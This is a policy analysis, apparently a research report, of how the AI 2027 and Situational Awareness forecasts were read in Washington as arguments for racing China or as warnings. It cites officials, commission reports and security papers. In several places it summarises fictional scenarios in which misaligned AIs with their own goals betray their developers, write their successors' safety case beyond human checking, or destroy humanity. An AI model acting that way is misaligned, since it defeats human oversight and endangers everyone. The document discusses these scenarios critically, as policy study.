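How AI 2027 was written also affects how much weight each ending deserves. The race ending came first. It was written one period at a time by asking what would happen next, with several restarts and no particular conclusion in mind. The slowdown ending was added afterwards to give a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. Kokotajlo and Lifland found it harder to write because they had to get from a bad situation to a good result. The race ending is therefore their best guess about what would happen, while the slowdown ending is closer to their best guess about how humans might keep control if things had already gone that far. Readers can easily take the two for equally likely futures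 because they choose between them at the bottom of the same page.

AI 2027's summary page draws lessons from the story that are hard to read as support for racing. It predicts that an international race to superintelligence will lead the competitors to cut corners on safety. It also predicts that the race will end in war, a deal or "effective surrender", because the leading country will gain a decisive advantage and the others will try to prevent this. A hawk could accept the second lesson and aim for the other side's surrender. The first is harder to reconcile with racing, because in the story American leaders cut corners even though they are ahead.

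### Whether safety and victory become the same goal

One critic of *AI 2027* objects that readers come away with a different message from the one its authors intended. The rivalry with China drives the plot from mid-2026 onwards, and the critic thinks the thriller elements overwhelm the safety warning. Only an American company ever builds an aligned AI in the story. If Chinese AI is always misaligned and American AI might not be, then making AI safe and making sure America wins require the same thing. Readers would then learn from the story that it matters a great deal who builds superintelligence first.

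A defender of the scenario replied that whether the AI is aligned matters much more than who builds it first. The endings diverge at the committee's vote on whether to race or slow down. America survives if it slows down, but if it races, its AI kills everyone and beating DeepCent makes no difference. The defender also imagined China slowing down to align its AI while America raced ahead with a misaligned one. In that case, the American AI would either destroy the world or hand it to the Chinese Communist Party, much as DeepCent-2 betrays China in the story.

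The defender is right about what causes the catastrophe. DeepCent's AI is dangerous because the company builds on a model stolen from OpenBrain, has fewer alignment experts and is too far behind to slow down, not because the AI is Chinese. In the race ending, OpenBrain also fails to slow down, even though it is ahead. In the slowdown ending, American policy makes the danger from DeepCent worse. Cyberattacks and the concentration of chips at OpenBrain put more pressure on DeepCent to hurry, and it builds a misaligned AI as a result.

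Despite this explanation, the critic has a point. A reader who remembers the outcomes better than the reasons for them will recall that China stole from America, that China did not slow down, and that the one good future left America dominant. All three are true of the plot. A branch in which China solved alignment first, or in which both countries stopped together, would have made it much harder to confuse safety with American victory. AI 2027 gives China the weaker position because it forecasts that China would have far fewer chips, but it could have varied that assumption in one of the branches.

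The belief that America must beat China predates AI 2027, but its plot lets readers who already hold that belief keep it.

### Why a hopeful ending can reassure a hawk

Max Harms, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the slowdown ending is too hopeful, and much of the plot supports him. OpenBrain catches Agent-4 before it has finished designing its successor. Researchers then go from a misaligned model to an aligned one in about three months, although the field had failed to solve the problem in years. China considers war and decides against it. Several members of the committee fantasise about taking over the world, but none of them tries. Safer-4 turns out to be aligned, even though by the time OpenBrain builds it, AIs have written most of the tests and most of the argument that it is safe, and the human researchers know that they could not detect a mistake.

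The ending depends on all of this going right, and a reader caught up in the story may not notice how much luck that takes. A reader who misses it will conclude that the United States can delay safety work until the evidence is alarming, slow down for a few months, and still win. Someone who already favours racing can accept this without changing their position much. They can support a brief slowdown in an emergency while continuing to build data centres and restrict chip exports, because in the story America's advantage in computing power makes the slowdown possible. They do not need a treaty either, since the President rejects a compromise with China, chooses victory, and gets both peace and the end of Communist rule.

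The same ending might also make a hawk more willing to slow down. The main objection to a pause is that China would overtake America during it, a worry that Vice President JD Vance has raised. In the slowdown ending, China does catch up, but America still wins. Someone who finds that believable has less reason to side with the six committee members who voted to keep Agent-4 running. But it also matters when they would agree to stop, because the fictional committee stops at nearly the last possible moment, and a real one that waited as long might be too late.

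In the slowdown ending, a committee of executives and officials controls the strongest AI, and the American-led world government answers to whoever controls that committee, so this ending is not a clear victory for democracy either. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the scenario's two outcomes as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI 2027 team has since recommended a verified slowdown agreed between the United States and China, which happens in neither ending. A hawk who is satisfied with the slowdown ending is therefore accepting a future that the team wants to avoid.

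## What officials said and official documents recommended

Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027* and later answered a question about whether the American government could pause AI development, in a few sentences near the end of a long interview about religion, trade and immigration. It is much harder to show that other official statements were responses to either text, though they look like responses because they speak of a race or propose a Manhattan Project.

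### Vance on a pause

In May 2025, Vance told Ross Douthat, a columnist for *The New York Times*, that he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on", according to a machine-made transcript of the interview (Metacast, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*). Vance did not name the paper in the transcript, but he almost certainly meant *AI 2027*, because Douthat had interviewed Kokotajlo earlier that month (Douthat 2025, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*).

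Douthat mentioned the arms race and asked whether the government could take a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control in some way short of a *Terminator*-style machine uprising. Vance replied that he did not know. He said that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI".

One critic of *AI 2027* thinks Vance's answer proves that the scenario failed as a warning, because he had read a story in which racing kills almost everyone and still thought of losing the race when asked about stopping. A defender replies that American policymakers have treated new technologies as contests with China for more than a decade, and that it was therefore a considerable success that Vance took the idea of a pause seriously and objected only that China might not join in.

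Vance's objection to a pause probably did not come from *AI 2027*, although the interview doesn't show what he thought before he read it. His colleague David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, had made a similar argument before the scenario came out. In January 2025, Donald Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on the same day that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Sacks said that Biden's order had hampered American companies "without asking whether China would do the same", as Transformer quotes him. The scenario may still have affected how Vance used the objection, since Sacks was dismissing a regulation outright, whereas Vance was explaining why he was undecided.

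Vance's answer also leaves more room for a joint pause than the critic allows. He asked whether China would pause too, and did not say that pausing would be wrong. An agreement that both countries could verify would remove much of his objection. Chinese leaders in *AI 2027* seek such an agreement several times, but Vance did not mention this and Douthat did not ask.

Elsewhere in the interview, Vance did not seem to accept the timetable of *AI 2027*, in which AI overtakes every human AI researcher by September 2027. He expected AI to make most workers more productive without replacing them. As an example, he said there are more bank tellers now than when the cash machine arrived. He thought truck drivers might get more sleep and higher wages. When Douthat observed that this implied a relatively slow pace of change, Vance agreed. Someone who expects such gradual change has no pressing reason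 to decide how a pause would work.

He was more worried about teenagers who grow attached to chatbots and stop dating, and about AI that could break into bank accounts or disrupt communications in space. He also said the American government was not equipped to give the world moral leadership on AI, and that he hoped Pope Leo XIV would.

Vance has kept to similar themes since. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) reports that he called the use of AI for marital advice "kind of satanic" but still favours innovation without "excessive regulation". Earlier in 2026 he told Air Force Academy graduates that humans, not machines, must make life-and-death decisions. This remark comes closest to *AI 2027*, since both militaries give their AIs increasing authority in its race ending. But people have long said the same about autonomous weapons, and Vance could easily have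 held this view without reading the scenario.

His answer about the pause fits the reading of the two texts as arguments for racing China, even though his expectations about work are consistent with rejecting their premises. The two positions are compatible because a politician can doubt that superintelligence is near and still refuse to let China have it first.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress on relations with China. In November 2024, five months after *Situational Awareness* appeared, the commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The proposal is the first recommendation in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the commission's annual report.

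The commissioners recommended that Congress let the executive branch sign broad, multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and fund them. They also recommended that Congress direct the Secretary of Defense to give supplies for AI a "DX" rating, which moves an order ahead of others in a supplier's queue. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, explained in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the government had also carried out the original Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme through contracts with industry. He said the commission had left the details to the executive branch.

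The recommendation matches the race reading more closely than anything in the other official documents discussed here. It also resembles the government project that Aschenbrenner predicted, but it does not name him, and no endnote gives a source for it. The commissioners say that the chapter draws on consultations with experts, open-source research and a hearing, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024). The hearing took place on February 1, four months before Aschenbrenner published his essay, so nobody there could have been repeating it, but the experts whom the commission consulted might have read it.

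Kuiken told Axios that he had proposed the idea to his fellow commissioners, and did not say where he got it. Aschenbrenner is one possible source, but Sam Altman was telling intelligence officials about a supposed Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" as early as 2017. The Manhattan Project is also an obvious comparison for any American who wants the government to build something powerful quickly.

Aschenbrenner gave priority to security, whereas the two steps in the commissioners' proposal concern money and supplies. They separately recommended keeping China-based investors off the boards of American technology start-ups, partly to reduce the risk of espionage, but this is a much smaller measure than locking down the laboratories. Either the commissioners arrived at their proposal by another route, or they borrowed Aschenbrenner's project without most of the precautions he considered essential.

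Axios asked Kuiken how the commission had considered the risk of humans losing control of AGI. He said that he would rather the American government have the capability than the Chinese government, and that there were "definitely risks along the way" which people would have to discuss. Most of his answer was about which government should have AGI, not whether anyone could control it. If a system has its own goals, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*, the nationality of its developers offers little protection.

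Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, was equally untroubled by the lack of regulation. He thought the Trump administration was not completely opposed to rules for AI and said he would worry more if Americans were "complacent and asleep at the switch" while China surged ahead.

### The evidence for a Chinese race

When the commission published its report, one of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the report for support for this claim. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, which he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum the same day, he wrote that the report mentions AGI only a handful of times in almost 800 pages, always where the commissioners recommend that the United States race to build it. He found plenty about China's wish to lead the world in AI, but no evidence that China was trying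 to build AGI.

In its account of chips, computing power and models, the chapter on emerging technologies supports what he said. It describes Chinese subsidies for chip factories, Huawei's attempt to build a rival to Nvidia's software, the government's plan to spread AI through industry, and military uses such as autonomous vehicles and data processing. It also concludes that the United States leads in most of the things AI requires, including advanced chips, total computing power and models. This describes a serious industrial and military competitor, and would justify many of the commission's other recommendations, such as restrictions on Chinese robots, without any reference to AGI.

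Lovely compared the claim about China with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The warning helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a large military build-up, but the Soviets turned out to have four intercontinental missiles, while the Americans had dozens. The comparison is apt in that a mistaken belief about a rival can start an arms race. But the commissioners' claim was about China's intentions, which are harder to check than the number of missiles it has. They did not claim that China was ahead in AI.

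Lovely also found elementary mistakes. The document refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and calls OpenAI a model when it is a company. More consequentially, it defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans in every cognitive domain, then adds that these systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The first description fits AGI as most people use the word, and the second is close to superintelligence. A programme could meet the first target years before the second, and the two would differ greatly in their military effects and in the risk of losing control. Congress would therefore not know what it was paying for or when the project had succeeded.

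A forum commenter called Seth welcomed the criticism but thought parts of it were weak. He argued that the 2017 Chinese plan Lovely had quoted was weak evidence of what China's leaders privately wanted in 2024, and that someone could get the technical details wrong and still be right that AGI would matter enormously. Seth doubted that China was racing yet, and expected American behaviour to influence whether it started. Lovely replied that the commission's failure to find evidence of a Chinese race was itself fairly convincing evidence against one, and that a body proposing an arms race should have someone check its draft.

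Lovely has good reason to say that the report does not support Helberg. But the commission's failure to find a Chinese AGI programme may be weak evidence that none exists, because the chapter relies on public sources, and a government racing in secret would try to keep its programme out of them.

Kuiken's case for the project is an argument from caution, so a lack of evidence for a Chinese programme cannot refute it. He told Axios that Americans should assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than they had thought. By the same reasoning, officials should also prepare for undetected faults in American AI systems, but the commission's proposal includes no such preparation.

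### How influential the essay was

People often describe *Situational Awareness* as influential. Transformer calls it "widely read" but gives no readership figures and names no official who changed a policy because of it. The essay drew a great deal of public attention, which makes the description plausible, but officials may read and discuss an essay without acting on it.

Even a policy that closely matched Aschenbrenner's advice would be weak evidence of his influence, because others were giving similar advice at the time. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed an "entente strategy" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A group of allied democracies would build powerful AI quickly while denying their rivals the necessary chips. Authoritarian countries could then either become liberal democracies and share the economic benefits, or face an opponent with AI-enhanced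 armed forces. Amodei credited the idea to a draft from the think tank RAND. An official who wanted a coalition to outpace China and then offer it a deal could have got the idea from Aschenbrenner, Amodei, RAND, or a colleague who had read any of them.

Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation about AI with Biden's most senior officials came back to China. Aschenbrenner published Situational Awareness seven months before Biden left office, but the administration's main chip controls were older than the essay, so at most he could have given those officials further reasons to continue.

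Congressional testimony raises the same problem, because witnesses can describe a race with China without referring to AGI. Alexandr Wang, then head of the defence contractor Scale AI, told a House Armed Services subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. He said the winner would be the country that could "most rapidly and effectively integrate new technology into war-fighting". A country could win by this standard with fairly ordinary AI if its armed forces adopted it well.

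### A race to spread American technology

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, three months after *AI 2027*. The plan opens by stating that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance in AI". Someone who had just read *Situational Awareness* or *AI 2027* could easily take this to be the race that Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo had described.

Most of the plan, however, concerns the use and sale of AI. According to Transformer, the administration sought dominance by getting as many people as possible to adopt American technology. It proposed to remove regulatory barriers, speed up the construction of data centres, discourage states from regulating AI, and have government departments, especially the Department of Defense, buy more AI. Sacks said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's".

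Several of the people responsible for this policy did not expect AGI soon. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea that it was imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". He rejected the premises of both texts, although he served an administration that constantly spoke of a race. An official's use of the word "race" is therefore weak evidence that he has adopted the race reading. In the two texts, the race has something like a finishing line, after which the winner may dominate everyone else for good. The word can also mean a contest for customers, in which a country that falls behind one year can recover the next.

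The difference matters most for chip exports. Aschenbrenner feared that China would outbuild the United States, and in *AI 2027* China's greatest weakness is its shortage of chips. Either account is a reason to sell China as few advanced chips as possible. Sacks argued that letting Chinese AI run on American chips was better than giving China a reason to develop its own. Nvidia, which makes the chips, called export controls "misguided" and said that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Selling the chips may be sound commercial strategy if AGI is decades away, but it could help China build AGI if the technology is only two years away.

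Like Aschenbrenner's programme, the plan calls for many more data centres and the power stations to run them, and an investor or official who expected AGI by 2027 would have welcomed that part. But a government can want data centres for jobs, exports or ordinary military software, so their presence in the plan doesn't show that it was written with AGI in mind.

Lobbying may explain the plan's language better than Situational Awareness or AI 2027 does. When the administration asked for comments on the plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission and used the rivalry to support every proposal, including faster construction of data centres and fewer copyright restrictions on AI training material. A year earlier, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had paid for a campaign against a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The campaign's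 website warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

If she is right, officials' public statements are an unreliable guide to their reasons. An official may describe a policy as part of a race because he believes in the race, or because this is the easiest way to get the policy through Congress.

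### Washington in 2026

In 2026, a research group at the commission that had proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI published *Two Loops*. The paper repeats the 2024 definition of AGI in a glossary, but its main concern is China's factories. Chinese companies release open models, which anyone can download and which need less computing power to use. As manufacturers use these models, they produce industrial data that can improve the next generation. *Two Loops* concludes that this could give China an advantage even if American controls on computing power for training succeed. The competition it describes is closer to Sacks's than to Aschenbrenner's. The paper comes from researchers, however, and does not withdraw the commissioners' recommendation.

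The warning reading has also had supporters in Congress, although they may not have taken it from either text. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on a panel at the Capitol with two Chinese scientists and called for more international cooperation on regulating AI. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Like Kuiken before him, Bessent treated safety largely as a matter of which country was in charge.

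Yet *The Wall Street Journal* reported, according to Transformer, that the American and Chinese governments were weighing official talks about AI, with Bessent leading the American side. In September 2026 Axios reported that they had agreed to a dialogue on superintelligence. An agreement to talk does not commit either country to slow down, and governments often negotiate with rivals they are still trying to beat, as both do in *AI 2027*. Still, regular talks would give American officials a chance to ask the Chinese government directly Vance's question about a pause.

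## How security analysts reviewed the two texts

Officials have rarely explained why they accept or reject the two forecasts, but analysts who write for them have to give reasons. Several read *Situational Awareness* as a call to race China and objected to it for that reason, though they disagreed about where its argument fails. Some doubted that AGI would arrive by 2027, and others that a country with a short lead could dominate a rival with nuclear weapons. A few accepted that the stakes were high and asked how the United States should guard its work on AGI.

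### Whether AGI is close

In August 2024, Kannegieter disputed Aschenbrenner's timetable in Lawfare. He denied that GPT-4 matched a smart high-school student, since it could not drive a car and invented cases when writing legal briefs. Its accuracy at arithmetic with numbers of five or more digits never exceeded 10%. On ARC, a set of abstract puzzles that test reasoning about unfamiliar problems, the best model scored 43%, while people averaged 84%. He concluded that models matched patterns in their training data and did not reason. He thought Aschenbrenner was simply trusting researchers to solve both this problem and a coming shortage of data within three years.

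One of Kannegieter's examples is out of date. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the puzzles, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the original set (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026). This does not prove Aschenbrenner right about 2027, because a model can solve puzzles without being able to do a researcher's job.

Kannegieter's argument about policy has held up better. He warned that leaders who expect an existential contest to end within a few years "could potentially rationalize almost anything" to win it. He compared this to the domino theory, the Cold War belief that if one country fell to communism its neighbours would follow, which helped lead the United States into the Vietnam War. If AGI were even ten years further off, researchers would have time to work on alignment and governments to build trust.

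This argument depends almost entirely on when AGI will arrive. Kannegieter does not examine what China intends or whether a lead would be decisive once AGI arrived. He accepts that drastic steps such as nationalising the laboratories "might be necessary" if the threat were imminent. A reader who later decides that AGI is close will find much less in his review that argues against racing.

*The AI guys meet national security*, an essay published about a week after *Situational Awareness*, is more dismissive. Its author thinks superintelligence will probably not transform the world by 2030, or at all, but admits knowing little about the technology's limits and concentrates on politics. Data centres on the scale Aschenbrenner describes would need permits and environmental approval, and the author accuses him of assuming that such obstacles will vanish once AI looks promising enough. The author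 also expects people who question the build-out to be accused of treason. That worry fits the reading of *Situational Awareness* as an argument for racing China, but the author overlooks how much Aschenbrenner himself wants to restrict AI companies for security reasons.

The reviewer does not want China to rule the world either, but finds it odd that someone who predicts an unrecognisable future should fear such a familiar enemy, and asks why a superintelligence would care about nationality. This objection works only if nobody controls the superintelligence. If developers can make it obedient, as Aschenbrenner expects, its owner's nationality matters a great deal. The reviewer asserts that "basic common sense" rules out such control, without arguing for it.

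### Writers who accepted the stakes

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) calls Aschenbrenner's essay an "influential manifesto" and starts from a similar view of what is at stake. Its authors, whose main concern is theft, believe that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory. They spent a year investigating how the United States could set up and secure a national superintelligence project, and warn that this would not be easy.

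Zweibelson, who has worked in the American defence community for more than thirty years, rates AGI's military importance even higher. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, his article for the Marine Corps University, he argues that AGI would be a weapon beyond even nuclear precedents and that conventional strategy could not contain it. The article includes a short scenario in which an American AGI takes control of the country's defences on 27 May 2030. Within 12 hours its Chinese counterpart judges it to be an almost certain threat and responds. The two systems destroy each other, along with nearly all advanced technology, and neither country is sure who won. Zweibelson wants the "Free World" to win the race, but his scenario gives readers a strong reason to fear its outcome.

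### What Lawfare's listeners heard about AI 2027

Lawfare covered *AI 2027* with an interview instead of a review. In the transcript by Frazier and colleagues, the host, law professor Kevin Frazier, does not judge the scenario's date or its claim that a short lead could be decisive. But his summary of the plot sounds like a spy thriller. China "wakes up" and steals a model in a "great plot twist", and the American president "naturally" retaliates with a cyberattack. Frazier does not mention that China later asks for a treaty.

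Kokotajlo told listeners that the United States and China reach a deal in both endings of AI 2027 instead of going to war. This is accurate, but both deals come after the two countries have raced to superintelligence, and neither is an agreement to slow down. Someone who heard only the interview could easily be misled into thinking that racing does not get in the way of diplomacy.

Frazier then asked what people should take away from the scenario. Lifland hoped they would feel that something this drastic could happen. He wanted governments to prepare for emergencies and the public to know more about what happens inside AI companies. Kokotajlo said he was not aiming at any one lesson. He thought some readers might learn how AGI could arrive, and others might start to worry about which executive would control an obedient AGI. Neither man named beating China as a lesson or told this security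 audience that the United States should avoid a race.

### Whether a lead would defeat a nuclear power

The most detailed challenge to the idea of a decisive lead is in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers that RAND commissioned with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The collection cites *Situational Awareness* but not *AI 2027*.

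In his paper, the political scientist James Fearon cites Aschenbrenner as one of many writers who compare AGI to the invention of nuclear weapons. He also cites a report from CNAS, a Washington think tank, which predicts that AI will change warfare even more than nuclear weapons did. Fearon thinks these comparisons misunderstand what was new about the bomb. Until 1945 a country had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, but a nuclear state can destroy them even while losing on the battlefield. This is why the United States cannot safely invade North Korea, despite having thousands more warheads and a much larger economy.

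To give its owner command over a nuclear rival, AGI would have to destroy the rival's weapons before it could fire them or stop nearly all of them from arriving. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could do both, but Fearon doubts it. An attacker would have to find every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden store of warheads at almost the same moment, and thousands of separate steps would have to work. Nobody could rehearse such an attack under real conditions, so even a superintelligence could not reliably estimate its chances. The defender could make the task harder with decoys. A determined enemy could also get around missile defence by smuggling bombs into the country or sending them into its ports by underwater drone.

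Fearon also objects to arguments that assume AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow. If it could brainwash a country's generals, for example, no defence would be possible. But the sensible response would then be to stop everyone from building it, by force if necessary, because no government, including one's own, could be trusted with such power. The case for letting any country win the race therefore weakens as AGI's assumed power grows.

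Fearon says his argument does not depend much on when AGI arrives, so unlike Kannegieter's, it would still hold if AGI came soon. It does depend on defenders having time to adapt, although existing submarines and mobile launchers already give them some protection. The argument is also narrow. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help China in the early stages of an attack on Taiwan. He is more worried that AGI would help individuals and small groups make biological weapons, which he thinks might give Washington and Beijing a reason to cooperate. He takes no position on AI systems that pursue goals of their own, so a reader could accept his view of nuclear deterrence and still fear the race ending of *AI 2027*.

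### Speed, caution and arms control

The other contributors disagree about whether a race would make the world safer. The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the years before AGI will be the most dangerous, because governments will not be able to tell what their rivals have. She compares them to the period from 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks moving faster could shorten the dangerous period, and that AGI could later help leaders predict how a rival would respond to a threat. She wants governments and companies to be able to see one another's progress through published test results and the computing power they use. Aschenbrenner also wants speed, but he wants the laboratories to keep their most important discoveries secret.

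Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, considers speed itself the danger. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written policies under which they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. Companies that once held models back for months before release now often give outside testers only days or weeks. He expects competition to make governments hand more military decisions to machines as well, until automated forces start a war before people can stop it. He proposes common safety and security standards, backed by inspectors who track advanced chips and by penalties for countries that break the rules.

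These two papers undermine the assumption that people who expect AGI soon will favor racing to build it. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will do almost every valuable task that a person can do on a computer, which is close to the timetable in *AI 2027*, and he wants restraint. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away and wants acceleration. Their disagreement depends on whether competitors would stay transparent under pressure. If Brundage is right about how companies behave, the transparency that Kreps's plan requires is likely to be among the first things they give up.

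Karl Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s, but he argues that a government might attack a rival's data centres if it believed the rival was about to gain a permanent advantage, even if that belief was wrong. He suggests that governments can discourage such attacks by protecting their facilities, threatening retaliation or offering rewards for restraint. He also doubts that China would necessarily attack, because its leaders might be content to let Americans reach AGI first, then steal the results and put them to better use. In that case, speeding up the American programme would give China the research sooner without giving the United States an advantage.

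Mueller took the argument further in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026). Frelinger and Mueller argue that an all-out race, driven by belief in an overwhelming first-mover advantage, seriously endangers the United States. They recommend making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, which would give an enemy less reason to try one. Unlike a pause, this would let American progress continue, but without an all-out race.

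The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why a treaty would be difficult. Military and civilian AI look so alike that inspectors could not tell them apart without seeing a country's industrial and military secrets. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military systems to carry recognisable features, such as distinct hardware. They admit that the plan works only if being first to AGI does not let a country eliminate its adversaries. Aschenbrenner rejects an early treaty because he thinks it would let a country do that. The disagreement about arms control is therefore largely a disagreement about whether a lead would be decisive. If Fearon's argument is sound, cooperation is more realistic.

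### Several races instead of one

In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Colin Kahl, who headed policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, and Jim Mitre of RAND accept the idea of a race but describe five of them, only one of which is to reach AGI. The United States and China are also competing to use AI in their armed forces and intelligence agencies, to spread it through their economies, and to supply the rest of the world with chips, data centres and technical standards. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which both countries should avoid.

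The analysts think America has a narrow lead in the race to AGI, with the best Chinese models only months behind. Its position is less secure in other areas of AI competition. China can move commercial technology into its army more easily, installs more industrial robots than any other country, and offers cheap systems to developing countries that American companies neglect. If both countries soon have similar models, the one that uses them better will gain more than the one that built them first. America could therefore reach AGI first and still fall behind if its government put everything into that goal.

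Aschenbrenner would agree with much of Kahl and Mitre's programme, including export controls, more electricity and better security at the laboratories. But they also want the United States and China to share information about AI accidents and safety methods while they compete, whereas he would offer China a deal only once America was sure to win. Kahl and Mitre give less guidance on conflicts between the races. For example, the armed forces could adopt new models faster by testing them less, which would help in one race and hurt in another, and they don't say in their summary which race should take priority.

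Other security writers have also disputed the idea that the race has a finish line, though their target was usually the American government rather than Aschenbrenner. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, argues that neither the United States nor China can achieve true dominance in technology. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* similarly criticizes Washington for assuming that the contest with Beijing will be decisive.

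Sam Roggeveen, in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, quotes the China analyst Dan Wang, who expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence. Wang argues that unless the advantage were immediately decisive, America would lose its monopoly, as it did with the bomb. Roggeveen is less sure that history supports this argument. It mattered enormously who built the bomb first in the Second World War, but coming second or third mattered less in the Cold War. Whether AI is a race therefore depends partly on which of the two conflicts the rivalry with China resembles.

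### Which reading prevailed

The table groups the main responses by the reading they most resemble. It leaves out Frazier, who gave no verdict, and Kreps, who wants speed for reasons other than beating China.

| Reading | Writer | When AGI arrives | Whether a lead is decisive | China | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Race** | Zweibelson | 2030 in his scenario | AGI exceeds nuclear weapons | A rival whose AGI may attack | Win, and avert the remaining risks |
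| **Loss of control** | Brundage | By the end of 2027, for computer work | Fears war if states believe it | A rival with some shared interests | Verified safety standards |
| **Theft** | *America's Superintelligence Project* | No date given | Accepts very high stakes | Already inside the laboratories | Secure a national project |
| **Rejected premises** | Kannegieter | Probably well after 2027 | Not examined | Not examined | Use the extra time for safety and trust |
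| **Rejected premises** | *The AI guys meet national security* | Perhaps never | Doubts anyone could control it | Unwelcome, but an odd thing to fear most | Keep normal political limits |
| **Rejected premises** | Fearon | Makes little difference | Not against a nuclear state | Deterrence still works | Avoid panic and limit new weapons |
| **Rejected premises** | Kahl and Mitre | No date given | Perhaps not | Close behind, and ahead in manufacturing | Compete broadly and cooperate on safety |

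Most of these writers disputed the timeline or the idea of a single finish line, and few took either text as a reason to race to AGI. But those who rejected Aschenbrenner's premises did not necessarily oppose competition with China. Kahl and Mitre wanted the United States to compete in more areas than he did. Kannegieter and *The AI guys meet national security* agreed with hawkish readers about what *Situational Awareness* recommends but rejected the recommendation.

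The table cannot show how common each view is, because reviewers tend to write when they object. The RAND collection's editors chose papers that approached the subject from different perspectives, so its balance of opinion partly reflects their choices. Its contributors also do not speak for serving officials, and RAND states that its publications do not necessarily reflect the opinions of its clients and sponsors.

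Unpublished opinion may be more alarmed than the published reviews. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* is sceptical about both texts and calls *AI 2027* a "speculative smorgasbord" of security worries. Yet it describes the scenario as capturing "fears that are more widely shared in the defense intellectual community". It quotes a passage in which fictional defence officials wonder whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". If real defence staff ask the same question, the published reviews understate how many of their readers find a decisive lead plausible.

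## Theoretical arguments about racing and about describing a race

Even if the defence staff who fear a decisive lead are right that a country a few months ahead in AI could leave its rivals defenceless, it does not follow that the United States should race. Several researchers argue that this premise, which *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* share, counts against racing because it also makes a race extremely dangerous. Other critics think that describing a race with China could help to start one. These two criticisms are independent, because a forecast could set off a race even if it were a poor reason for one, and a forecast that was a good reason to race could change nothing if governments had already made up their minds.

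### How the case for racing turns against itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept, for the sake of argument, the case for racing and ask what else it implies. They find that it assumes both that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive strategic advantage and that governments are rational, put their own survival first and understand what is at stake. A government that did not understand superintelligence would have no reason to race for it.

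The assumption that powerful AI would give a decisive advantage requires the improvement to come suddenly, since rivals could match a gradual one or see it coming and interfere. The improvement also has to overcome nuclear deterrence, which Fearon thinks is unlikely. Katzke and Futerman simply grant that both conditions would be met.

They then argue that if China understood that an American project would soon leave it unable to defend itself, it would have reason to attack the data centres and chip factories before the project finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope that the war stayed limited. China would risk American retaliation, but if it didn't attack, it would almost certainly lose to a superintelligence.

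The United States could escape this danger in three ways, and each weakens the case for racing. China might not grasp the importance of superintelligence, but then there would be no Chinese project to beat. The Americans might hide their progress, but they would have to conceal enormous data centres, their electricity use and their supply chains from Chinese intelligence. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, in which case the race would be so close that neither side would have time to spare for safety. If Chinese spies can steal the work, the American lead disappears, and if they cannot, China has more reason to use force.

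This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner, who wants a two-year lead so that developers can pause when they see signs of danger. Such a lead would tempt China to attack if China could see it but could not close it by theft.

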